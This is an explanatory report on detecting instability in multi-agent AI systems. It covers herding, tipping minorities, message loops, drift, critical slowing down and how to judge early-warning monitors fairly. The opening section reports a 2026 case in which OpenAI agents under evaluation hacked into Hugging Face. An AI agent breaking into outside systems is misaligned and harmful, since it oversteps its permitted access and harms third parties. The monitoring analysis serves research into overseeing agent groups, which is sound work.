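# Leading Indicators and Outcome Metrics for Detecting Instability in Multi-Agent AI Systems

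## Outcome metrics, leading indicators and instability

A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents whose actions or messages affect one another, either directly or through a shared environment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text and can operate other programs when connected to suitable software. A group of such agents can become unstable even if each one behaves acceptably when tested alone. Operators usually notice instability from results such as failed tasks, losses or prices, and researchers have begun to ask whether other signals change sooner.

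In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its own models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly sixty per agent.

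The total of 70,000 messages in this case does not show that an indicator would have worked. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI wrote in August that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But anyone who looks back at a disaster chooses signals already knowing the outcome. Showing that an indicator would have warned in time requires a threshold chosen beforehand and a count of how often the same signal rises in evaluations that end harmlessly, and the message total provides neither.

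### Five kinds of instability

Instability here means a self-reinforcing departure from the system's normal operating range. Every study has to state its own rule for recognising instability, because a market's normal range has little in common with that of a team writing software.

Herding occurs when agents follow earlier choices instead of their own judgement, which makes those choices more conspicuous to later agents. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, produced herding in thirteen models using 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents worked without seeing the others' choices, while sixteen populations of 720 saw a running count of each song's recommendations. Eight of those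 sixteen also saw the titles sorted by popularity. When the counts were visible, all thirteen models moved away from their independent judgement, and populations of the same model diverged from one another in their choices. When the titles were sorted by popularity, the first thirty agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did, in every model.

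A committed minority can also take over a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and rewarded each pair for giving the same name. Once a population had settled on one name, they introduced agents that always gave the other. The whole population switched when these agents reached a critical number, but with fewer of them it only reached a mix of the two names. The models are old (Llama 2 and 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but *Indirect tipping* (2026) also finds a critical mass, which varies with the population size, the model and the competing conventions. An operator therefore cannot assume that a percentage of committed agents that is safe in one system is safe in another.

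Agents can get stuck in loops even when none of them is adversarial. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), honest agents arranged meetings by direct message. When one student met with one professor, one type of agent exchanged over a hundred messages per run, where a few would have been enough, because the two kept acknowledging each other after booking the meeting. Another type kept negotiating a group meeting without settling on a time, or gave different participants different times. The problem extends beyond scheduling, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system are also susceptible to resource-consuming loops.

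Drift is slower, and it is harder to tell when it began. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of models, mainly by translation, and found that small changes in phrasing, meaning or fact can accumulate and move the text progressively further from the original. Inside an organisation, changes to a claim's wording may matter less than changes to its certainty or authorization status. *EAIR* (2026), which classifies interaction risks among agents in companies, includes handoffs that change either of these, as when one agent's recommendation reaches the next as an approved decision. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, uses the term more broadly to cover departures from the original intent, breakdowns of consensus and unintended strategies. The paper is a single researcher's conceptual framework, so its vocabulary is useful but it provides weak evidence.

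Drift also does not fit the definition of instability well, because errors that accumulate at a steady rate do not reinforce themselves. The definition fits better when the chain pulls texts towards a particular end state, or attractor. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports such attractors, which were stronger for a text's toxicity than for its length.

The collapse of a shared resource is the easiest kind of instability to recognise. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other means of coordination, so they set up background programs that polled the system thirty times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117, about one in twenty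 thousand.

### Why tests of single agents can miss them

In all five cases an agent's input comes from other agents, but a test of one agent holds that input fixed. When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split an isolated population in half, the two halves gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations, so any of these models would have appeared stable in a single-agent test.

In one two-name case from the naming experiments, which Ashery and colleagues analyze step by step, agents without a memory had no measurable preference for either name. An agent that succeeded with a name used it again 99.4% of the time, and an agent that failed switched 97.3% of the time. By the third interaction, a preference for one name had appeared, and it determined which name the population agreed on. Testing agents without a memory could not have revealed this preference, because it arose from the agents'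 interactions with one another.

The other kinds are missed for simpler reasons. A loop forms only when another agent responds. A distortion too small to notice in one output grows over many handoffs. An agent that polls a queue thirty times a second may do no harm until dozens of others do the same, and agents running on the same model tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of a code base the same name.

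Evaluations of individual agents sometimes predict how a group will behave. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less. When Ashery and colleagues let agents choose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly preferred the letter A, and the population settled on it. However, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of LLM agents in simulated financial markets, argues that agent quality and collective behaviour can decouple in ways that no individual evaluation can detect. Researchers can measure a single agent's susceptibility by showing it an invented majority and recording whether it conforms, but this test doesn't establish whether one agent's conformity pushes the next agent hard enough to start a cascade, or whether the group later corrects itself.

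### Onset, lead time and a delay built into the outcome

An outcome metric measures the result one cares about, such as task failure, financial loss or the share of wrong decisions. A leading indicator, or precursor, is a measure that someone expects to change before the outcome metric does, though it may not. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a system that uses both. An evaluator judges the final answer of a three-agent team, and while the team works, software monitors it for loops, unstable tools and steps that add little information.

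Suppose twelve agents check invoices. In each round, every agent approves or rejects one invoice and reads the reasons the others gave in the previous round. The operator calls a round bad if at least four of the twelve decisions are wrong, and declares a failure after three bad rounds in a row. The onset is when the instability begins, according to a rule fixed in advance. In this example, it is the first of the three bad rounds. The operator also counts how many agents copy their reason from another agent, which is normally two.

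| Round | Wrong decisions | Copied reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 |
| 17 | 3 | 7 |
| 18 | 2 | 8 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 21 | 7 | 11 |
| 22 | 9 | 11 |

The operator can declare the failure only at the end of round 22, but the rule dates the onset to round 20. Lead time is the time from the first alarm to the onset:

$$\text{lead time} = t_{\text{onset}} - t_{\text{first alarm}}$$

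The outcome metric's lead time is 20 − 22 = −2 rounds, however accurately the operator counts errors. If seven copied reasons trigger the alarm instead, it comes in round 17, and the lead time is 20 − 17 = +3 rounds. This alarm's detection delay, the time from the first change in the signal to the alarm, is two rounds, because copying began to rise in round 15. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), on how adversaries capture groups of agents, has the same lag. It dates a capture to the first round of a three-round streak, which can't be confirmed until the third round.

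Waiting for three bad rounds in a row before sounding an alarm delays detection, but it prevents most false alarms, which are alarms where no instability follows. If each round in a healthy group has an independent 5% chance of being bad, a 100-round run has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one bad round (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994), but only about a 1.2% chance of containing three in a row. A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because sounding the alarm at every bad round gives a rate of 5% per healthy round but more than 99% per healthy run.

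The delay can also make a precursor look better than it is. A precursor that triggered an alarm in round 20 would be two rounds ahead of the outcome metric, but only because of the waiting period in the failure rule. The instability would already have begun, so the alarm would give no warning.

### Classifying, detecting, warning

Three different jobs go by the name of monitoring. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate them: to classify a finished run as failed or healthy, to detect a failure under way, and to warn before it begins. In the invoice group, an auditor who sorts the logs afterwards is classifying, an alarm in round 21 is a detection, and the alarm in round 17 is a warning. Only a warning leaves time to act before any of the failure has happened. (De Negri and colleagues subtract the onset from the alarm, so their warnings carry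 a minus sign.)

Research on single language models, rather than groups, has examined a failure with a clear starting point, in which the model begins to repeat itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. Only a few per cent of responses failed this way. That share is the base rate, the proportion of runs or time windows in which instability follows. When the base rate is low, accuracy is a nearly useless score, because if 2% of runs fail, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98% of the time.

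Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{fail}} > S_{\text{healthy}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{fail}} = S_{\text{healthy}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The formula includes neither the base rate nor time, so a detector that fires too late can still score well. De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that checks only whether a response has hit the length limit. Every repeating response does, so the rule reached an almost perfect AUROC, although it can fire only when the whole budget is gone. They also compared three probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes had nearly equal AUROCs,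 but one flagged more than three times as much of the stretch just before the onset as either of the others.

The same mistake is easy to make with groups of agents. The total number of messages will distinguish runs that ended in a loop from healthy ones very well, because looping agents keep sending messages, but it will do so late. The time left in a run after a warning shouldn't be used as a measure of lead time either. Li and colleagues report that, in failed runs that drew a warning, an average of 58.1% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) came after the first warning. This is a good reason to stop such runs and save money, but it does not establish that the warning preceded the onset, since a loop may have been running for some time when the software flagged it.

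### Where the terms come from

The idea of a leading indicator comes from research on business cycles. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the National Bureau of Economic Research selected statistical series that had reliably accompanied past recoveries. In 1950 their colleague Geoffrey Moore classified such series as leading, coincident or lagging by whether they usually turned before, with or after the general cycle. Industrial safety adopted the term but uses it more loosely. After an explosion killed fifteen people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an inquiry under James Baker criticised the company for relying on injury rates, which reveal little about the risk of an explosion. Safety engineers commonly count overdue inspections as leading and accidents as lagging because neglected maintenance comes earlier in the chain of causes, even if no one has measured how long before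 an accident the inspections fall behind. For groups of agents, the economists' sense is the one researchers can test, by measuring whether an indicator changes before the outcome does.

### Earlier, at the same rate of false alarms

In theory, some signals should change before outcomes do. One example is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances near certain tipping points. But an early alarm isn't enough to show that a signal is useful, since an alarm that goes off in round 1 of every run precedes every failure. A fair comparison holds the precursors and the outcome metric to the same limit on false alarms, the highest rate the operator will accept, and sets each threshold to meet that limit before the test. It then checks whether several precursors watched together reveal instability earlier than the outcomes do. In the invoice group, the three-round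 rule goes off by chance in about 1.2% of healthy runs. If the alarm based on copied reasons needs a threshold of ten instead of seven to match that rate, it moves from round 17 to round 20 and no longer gives an earlier warning than the three-round rule.

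## Why a system may change before it fails

The order in the invoice example, with copying rising before errors, is an assumption. In a real system, some mechanism must make a signal change first. The best-studied candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system's recovery from disturbances can weaken while its average behaviour still looks normal. Most research on it comes from ecology and climate science, and the idea rests on a short piece of mathematics.

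### Slow recovery and its traces

Take a quantity x that fluctuates around a normal level μ, such as the share of agents in a group that approve an invoice. Random shocks of strength σ push x away from μ, and x returns at a rate k:

$$dx = -k(x-\mu)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

The first term pulls x back in proportion to its distance from μ, and the second adds the shocks. Without shocks, a displacement would shrink to a fraction e⁻ᵏᵗ of its original size after time t.

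Over a short time dt, the pull removes 2kV dt from the variance V, and the shocks add σ² dt. The variance settles where the two balance:

$$2kV = \sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2k}$$

For the lag-1 autocorrelation, compare two measurements an interval Δ apart. A fraction e⁻ᵏᐩ of the first displacement (with the exponent −kΔ) is still there at the second measurement, and the shocks in between have nothing to do with it. The correlation is therefore

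$$\rho = e^{-k\Delta}$$

With σ = 1 and one measurement per round, lowering k from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90. A disturbance then takes about seven rounds to fade by half, instead of less than one.

The variance and the autocorrelation both depend on more than the return rate k. Doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance, even if recovery does not change. The autocorrelation ρ does not depend on shock size, but it changes with the measuring interval Δ. For example, a system with k = 0.1 measured every ten rounds gives 0.37 again. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the return rate as the more fundamental measure and calculates it from the autocorrelation, as k = −ln(ρ)/Δ.

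The remaining question is why k should fall before a failure. The standard case is the fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, write it as

$$dx = -(x^2+\lambda)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where λ is a slowly changing condition that starts below zero. The stable state lies at x = √|λ|, and the rate of return to it is k = 2√|λ|. When λ reaches zero, k does too, and x runs away because it no longer has a state to return to. The table starts from k = 1 and follows the approach.

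| Distance to the tipping point covered | k | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0.90 |

The variance does rise tenfold, but most of the rise comes in the last tenth of the way to the transition. How late it comes depends on the kind of transition. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) gives the rates for several kinds. At a transcritical bifurcation, where a healthy state typically shrinks steadily to zero, k falls in proportion to the remaining distance, so the variance has risen tenfold once the system is 90% of the way there.

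Experiments in which researchers controlled how a system approached a fold support the theory. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews three examples. Yeast and cyanobacteria both recovered more slowly near a fold. In the third experiment, researchers added a predator to a lake to push it towards a sudden shift, and used a neighbouring lake as the control. In all three, the researchers had good grounds to expect a fold before they started measuring.

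### Estimating it from a record

An observer has to estimate the variance and autocorrelation of x from a record of its values. The usual method is to subtract a smoothed trend from the record and calculate both statistics in a sliding window. Without this subtraction, a slow drift can raise the autocorrelation even if recovery has not slowed, because it makes neighbouring values more alike. But if the trend follows the record too closely, subtracting it also removes the slow fluctuations that the observer is looking for.

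Kendall's tau then measures how consistently the statistic rises over time. It is the share of all pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For the five autocorrelations 0.37, 0.42, 0.40, 0.51 and 0.60, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A high tau is weaker evidence than it looks. Overlapping windows share most of their data, so their values change gradually and can produce a convincing trend by chance. Masuda also notes that no particular value of tau marks an approaching tipping point, that tau doesn't measure how far away the tipping point is, and that increasing noise alone can bring the tau of the variance close to 1. His alternative fits two curves to the variance, a straight line and one that rises ever more steeply towards a future tipping point, and raises an alarm when the second fits clearly better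 three times in a row. In 100 simulated approaches to a fold, it always raised the alarm in time, but its estimates of where the tipping point lay varied a good deal.

Short windows cause a more basic problem. With n measurements in the window, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation is roughly

$$SE(\rho) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}}$$

With 20 measurements and a true autocorrelation of 0.37, the standard error is 0.21, so estimates between −0.05 and 0.79 are within two standard errors of the true value. With 200 measurements, the standard error is still 0.07. Halfway to the fold, the autocorrelation has risen only from 0.37 to 0.49, and separating those values by two standard errors takes more than 400 measurements in each of two separate windows. A group of agents that finishes its job in 30 rounds doesn't produce enough measurements for this comparison.

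Measuring more often helps only up to a point. When measurements are dense, the relative error of k is about √(2/(kT)), where T is the length of the time window, so taking more measurements within the window barely reduces it. Estimating k = 0.1 to within 20% takes about 500 rounds, however many messages the software logs in each. But a window that long also contains a lot of old data from when the system was healthy, which delays the alarm.

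### Where the signal is missing or hidden

The derivation covers only systems that lose their stability gradually. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of Earth-system research, call this bifurcation-induced tipping and describe two other types. In noise-induced tipping, a large shock pushes the system into another stable state while k stays the same. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to follow, and it tips even though the same change would have been harmless if it had happened slowly. Critical slowing down does not reliably warn of either type.

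Both types have plausible counterparts among agents. In the herding that Hashemi and colleagues produced, the first thirty agents' choices strongly influenced which songs succeeded. This looks more like an early accident than a slow loss of stability, and it happens before an observer has a baseline for comparison. If an operator replaces the model behind every agent overnight, conditions change too fast for a trend to form.

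Boettiger and colleagues also collect cases from ecological models in which the indicators are misleading. In one, a prey population collapses after its variance has fallen. In another, variance and autocorrelation rise as predation increases, but the population changes smoothly and never collapses. In a third, which models juveniles, adults and predators, the signal appears only in the juveniles, and only when the random shocks affect juveniles alone.

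Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen work out this last difficulty for systems with many dimensions. Suppose that stability weakens along one direction, X, while an observer measures a mixture of X and an unrelated, stable fluctuation Y. The variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}} + \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2\beta}$$

Here σ_X and σ_Y are the strengths of the shocks as they appear in the mixture, and β is the rate at which Y recovers. Only the first term grows. In the example above, X contributes a variance of 0.5 at the start and 5 when k has fallen to 0.1. If Y contributes a constant 50, the total rises only 9%, from 50.5 to 55, while X's variance rises tenfold. An alarm set at 50% above the starting variance would go off 56% of the way to the tipping point if the observer measured X alone, but 99.96% of the way with Y mixed in, and by then a random shock would probably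 have tipped the system already. The observer would also think the tipping point was further away than it is. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety. This is a problem for groups of agents because the easiest quantity to log, such as the total number of messages, may have little to do with whatever is losing stability.

One system's failure can also cause another's. Ashwin and colleagues simulate a slow "upstream" system that drives a "downstream" system twenty times as fast, and both can tip through a fold. They extrapolate the trend in k² to predict whether a system will tip within a set time. This works well for the upstream system shortly before it tips, but skill drops quickly for earlier predictions. The downstream system may tip during or after the upstream transition, depending on the coupling. Predictions keep some skill if it tips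 afterward, but are no better than random guesses if it tips while the upstream system is still tipping, because nothing changes for the downstream system until the upstream one is already moving. A team of agents that depends on a shared database could be in this position. The team's own record would look healthy until the database began to fail, and any useful warning would be in the database's record.

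Extrapolation can also produce false alarms. In another of the simulations, the driving condition approaches the threshold and then turns back. Recovery slows down as the threshold nears, so the method predicts a collapse that never comes. A daily peak in workload could cause the same false alarm in an agent system every day.

### Bee colonies and epileptic seizures

Two field studies looked for slowing down where others had reported it or expected it. Neither found a signal that anyone could use.

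In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the theory applied to bee colonies. Three models of colony life all contain a transcritical bifurcation, so slowing down should occur. The researchers then simulated one of the models to find out how much data was needed to detect the slowing. With one year of data, they found no lasting significant trend at any sampling rate. With a 10,000-day record, the trends became significant after about 1,600 days, which is more than four years, but a colony infested with *Varroa* mites can collapse within one or two years.

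The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, and the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every twenty minutes. Proverbio and colleagues removed the trend from the data, calculated the indicators over a growing window that used only past data, and used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently each indicator rose.

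| Indicator | AUROC, daily averages | AUROC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in the healthy ones. A falling mean temperature separated the two groups slightly better than either. This fits the type of transition, because the mean is enough to track a state that shrinks steadily towards zero. But if each hive counts once, an AUROC comparing five hives with five has a standard error of about 0.19 when the indicator has no predictive power, so even 0.66 may be due to chance. Temperature was also a poor proxy for colony strength, since it stayed level in several hives while the number of bees fell.

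There is much more evidence on epilepsy. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people, covering 105 seizures and 1,647 recording sites. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds and compared the last four hours before each seizure with the rest of the record, leaving out the hour after a seizure began. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the intervals between seizures 19 times and repeated the comparison with the resulting times. A site passed if the real seizure times separated the two periods better than all 19 shuffled versions.

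About one site in seven passed, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. But at most of those sites, variance and autocorrelation were lower before seizures, which is the opposite of slowing down. After further checks, only two or three patients showed slowing down, at 1–2% of their sites. Both indicators also followed a strong 24-hour rhythm, which obscured changes on shorter timescales. Without the comparison to shuffled times, an analyst could easily have picked out a few seizures that followed a rising curve and reported a success.

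These studies don't refute the mathematics. Noise or fast change may cause seizures, as Wilkat and colleagues suggest, and the bee records were probably too short. But the studies show that a good theoretical reason to expect slowing down is not enough to justify an alarm, and the theoretical case is weaker for groups of AI agents than for bees.

### Do groups of language models slow down?

Some groups of language models have thresholds, such as the critical size of the committed minority in Ashery and colleagues' naming experiments. But having a threshold does not mean that a group recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches that threshold. Recovery slows only if the agents respond to one another strongly enough to sustain a disturbance.

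De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how strongly agents respond to their neighbours' answers when they have no task and nothing to argue about. Identical agents sit on a square grid, and each holds the answer yes or no. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it the answers of its four neighbours and asks which answer it would like to have. De Nobili varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, for three small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-4 mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

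From the logs he separated the models' own bias from the influence of neighbours. If s is the sum of the four neighbours' answers, with yes as +1 and no as −1, the fitted model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = 2(h + Js)$$

where h is the bias and J the coupling, or the strength of the neighbours' influence. The bias was much larger than the coupling throughout. Llama had the strongest coupling, about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its bias there was about 2.8. With those values, an agent whose four neighbours all hold the answer it disfavours still gives its favourite answer 94% of the time. The agents agreed because they shared a preference, and as the temperature rose and the preference weakened, order gave way to disorder in a smooth crossover. A true phase transition, with a critical point, did not appear.

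All three models nevertheless showed a peak in fluctuations, which can signal a tipping point. Phi-4 mini's peak grew with the size of the grid just as it does in the Ising model, a classic model of magnets that has a real critical point, yet Phi-4 mini's coupling was close to zero. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence.

A rough calculation explains why such a peak would not come with slower recovery. If every agent's neighbours are replaced by the group average m, which runs from −1 (all no) to +1 (all yes), the recovery rate per sweep (as many updates as there are agents) is

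$$k = 1 - 4J(1-m^2)$$

Without coupling, k is 1 at every temperature, and the autocorrelation from one sweep to the next stays at 0.37 while the fluctuations rise and fall. Only an alarm on fluctuations would go off. For Llama at its lowest temperature, the bias makes the group almost unanimous, so m² is close to 1 and k is about 0.999 despite the coupling. Recovery would slow down only if the coupling were strong and the bias weak. (With no bias, this approximation puts the critical coupling at 0.25, whereas the exact value for the Ising model on this grid is 0.44.) De Nobili did not measure autocorrelation times, which would test this prediction, but lists them as future work.

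His result may not hold for all groups of language models. The grids had at most 35 agents on a side, the models were small, and he reports that other prompts can dramatically change the balance of bias and coupling. The herding that Hashemi and colleagues observed, for instance, requires some coupling. It is unknown whether coupling in practical systems ever gets strong enough to slow recovery.

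### The claim that collapse gives no warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, make a much broader claim. They argue that adaptive systems with strong feedback lose their diversity abruptly, and that variance and autocorrelation give no notice of it. In their model, N options compete for shares, and the share P(s) of option s changes at each step according to

$$P_{t+1}(s) = (1-\beta)\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'} P_t(s')^{\alpha}} + \frac{\beta}{N}$$

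The exponent α sets how much popular options gain from being popular, and β is the share of fresh variety added at each step. Equal shares are stable while α is below 1/(1−β), and above that threshold one option takes over. With 50 options and β = 0.003, Truong and Truong calculate that crossing the threshold immediately cuts entropy, their measure of diversity, to about 30% of its maximum.

Truong and Truong may well be right about the abrupt drop, but their first theorem undercuts their claim about warnings. It shows that each step multiplies a small departure from equal shares by (1−β)α, which reaches 1 at the threshold. Departures therefore fade more slowly as the system nears the threshold, which is what critical slowing down means. With small random shocks, this factor is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of the shares, which is 0.5 at half the threshold, 0.9 at 90% of it and 0.99 at 99%.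 Truong and Truong assume that slowing down occurs only before continuous transitions and give the fold as an example, but the transition at a fold is abrupt, and the system still slows down before it.

A better reason to expect weak warnings in the same model is that the collapsed state already exists slightly below the threshold, so a random shock could push the system into it before the slowing became easy to see. This would be noise-induced tipping, and its frequency would depend on the size of the shocks, which the deterministic equation leaves out.

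The formula also describes a single model that trains repeatedly on its own output, not a group of agents, and the experiments use a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The manuscript, revised in March 2026, is a preprint from a private research studio. Its title page lists no journal, so it may not have been peer reviewed. This evidence is not a good reason for operators to stop looking for precursors.

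An operator could learn more from a direct test than from either theory. Wilkat and colleagues note that the ideal way to look for slowing down is to disturb the system slightly and watch it recover, which is rarely feasible in a brain. It is often feasible with software agents. An operator can copy a running group, change one agent's answer in the copies, and count the rounds until their average behaviour matches that of undisturbed copies again. This takes many copies because language model output is partly random, but the operator can measure k without waiting hundreds of rounds to build up a record.

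## What can be measured while agents interact

Copying a group of agents and disturbing the copy is the most direct way to measure recovery, but it also takes the most resources. The table compares this method with five families of measures that software can calculate from ordinary logs. All six also change for harmless reasons, so a reading is of little use until the operator knows what is normal in healthy runs of the same task.

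| Measure | Input | Change expected before failure | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cycles | Sender, recipient and time of each message | The same agents go round more often | A writer and a reviewer are revising a draft |
| Novelty of messages | Message texts | Falls | The agents have an answer and are confirming it |
| Diversity of actions | Type of each action | Falls if agents get stuck, rises if they flounder | The work has moved from research to writing |
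| Correlation between decisions | Each agent's decisions on the same items | Rises | The items have become easier, so everyone is right |
| Tool errors and budget use | Tool results, token counts | Rise | A brief outage, or a harder task |
| Recovery speed | Behaviour after a small deliberate change | Falls | The planted answer was correct and persuaded the others |

### Cycles, novelty and diversity

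Software finds cycles by drawing an arrow from sender to recipient for every message. Any reply completes a cycle, so the software has to count how often agents repeat the same cycle without doing anything new. Li and colleagues reduce each action to a short signature and flag signatures that repeat or alternate (ABAB). In one run their orchestrator, the agent that directs the other two, ordered the same search twice and then kept reopening the same pages. Every step returned normally, so a count of tool errors would have stayed at zero.

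Simpler rules are common. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026), an agent that makes the same tool call with identical arguments three times in a row has to give its final answer. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes the checks in widely used agent software: LangGraph stops after a set number of steps (25 by default), AutoGen can stop on a message count or token budget, and OpenHands looks for five patterns typical of stuck agents. Rules like these can miss agents that keep making the same point in new words.

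Developers can also look for possible loops before running anything. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) maps which parts of an agent program can lead to which others, identifies sets of parts that can all reach one another, and checks whether an effective limit covers each set. A visible exit is not enough, because the model's output may determine whether the program takes it, as with the outer loop in the paper's example. The resulting list of places where a loop could form helps an operator decide where to count cycles.

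Measuring novelty requires embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. If f(m) is the embedding of message m, one natural definition is

$$\text{novelty}(m_t) = 1 - \max_{s<t}\cos\big(f(m_t), f(m_s)\big)$$

A message that repeats an earlier one verbatim scores 0. The same calculation measures drift when it compares each message with the original instruction instead of with earlier messages. Li and colleagues, who use embeddings to check whether evidence supports an answer, warn that similarity can miss numerical errors and logical implication. "Pay £1,000" and "pay £10,000" may count as near-duplicates. During a run, their system uses a cruder test of novelty, counting new web addresses and newly extracted facts.

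Diversity of actions is usually expressed as Shannon entropy. If p(a) is the share of actions of type a,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

An agent that uses four actions equally often has an action entropy of 2 bits. If one action makes up 85% of its choices and the others 5% each, entropy falls to 0.85 bits. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) applies the formula to actions, tools and whole sequences of steps. Arigbabu notes that effective agents often explore widely at first and narrow down as evidence comes in, so entropy can fall during a healthy run. A fair test compares a run's entropy with that of healthy runs at the same stage.

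Entropy also depends on how the log labels actions. Arigbabu ran a study-planning agent on two software frameworks with different models, and both scored 2.322 bits (log₂ 5) because the software had recorded every run as the same five planning steps, once each. The score therefore reflected the logging format and could not have revealed a difference in behaviour.

Pooling a group's actions can also hide whether the agents are acting alike. Ten agents that each use a different tool all day have the same pooled entropy as ten agents that all rotate through the ten tools together. An operator worried about herding needs to measure diversity across agents at the same moment and on the same task.

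### Correlated decisions, tool errors and budgets

When agents start to follow one another, their decisions become correlated. If N agents' decisions each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation c, the variance of the group's average decision is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)c]$$

In the twelve-agent invoice group, a rise in c from 0 to 0.3 multiplies this variance by 4.3. The average is then as noisy as an average over about three independent agents, even though no single agent has become less reliable. The bracketed factor also determines the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which summarizes how strongly all the agents move together. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda, 2023) tests this eigenvalue as a warning signal in simulated networks.

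Agents may agree because they make the same mistakes or because they are all correct. Correlating their errors instead of their decisions distinguishes these cases, but it requires knowing the right answers, which are often available too late for a warning.

Tool errors are the easiest to count, as the share of all tool results that failed, but a high error rate doesn't always mean a bad outcome. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the rate reached a third after three attempts in a row to execute code failed, and the team of agents still finished with an answer that its evidence supported fairly well. Token use is just as ambiguous. The hardest tasks took about twice as many tokens as the easiest (16,389 against 8,152 on average), so an alarm at a fixed number of tokens would mostly flag hard tasks. Token use that continues while little new information comes in is more suspicious, and Li and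 colleagues have a separate warning for it.

### How many errors one error causes

None of these measures shows directly whether a disturbance will die out. The branching ratio R does. It is the mean number of further errors, or imitations, that one error directly triggers. One error leads to R others on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the mean size of the whole cascade, including the first error, is

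$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

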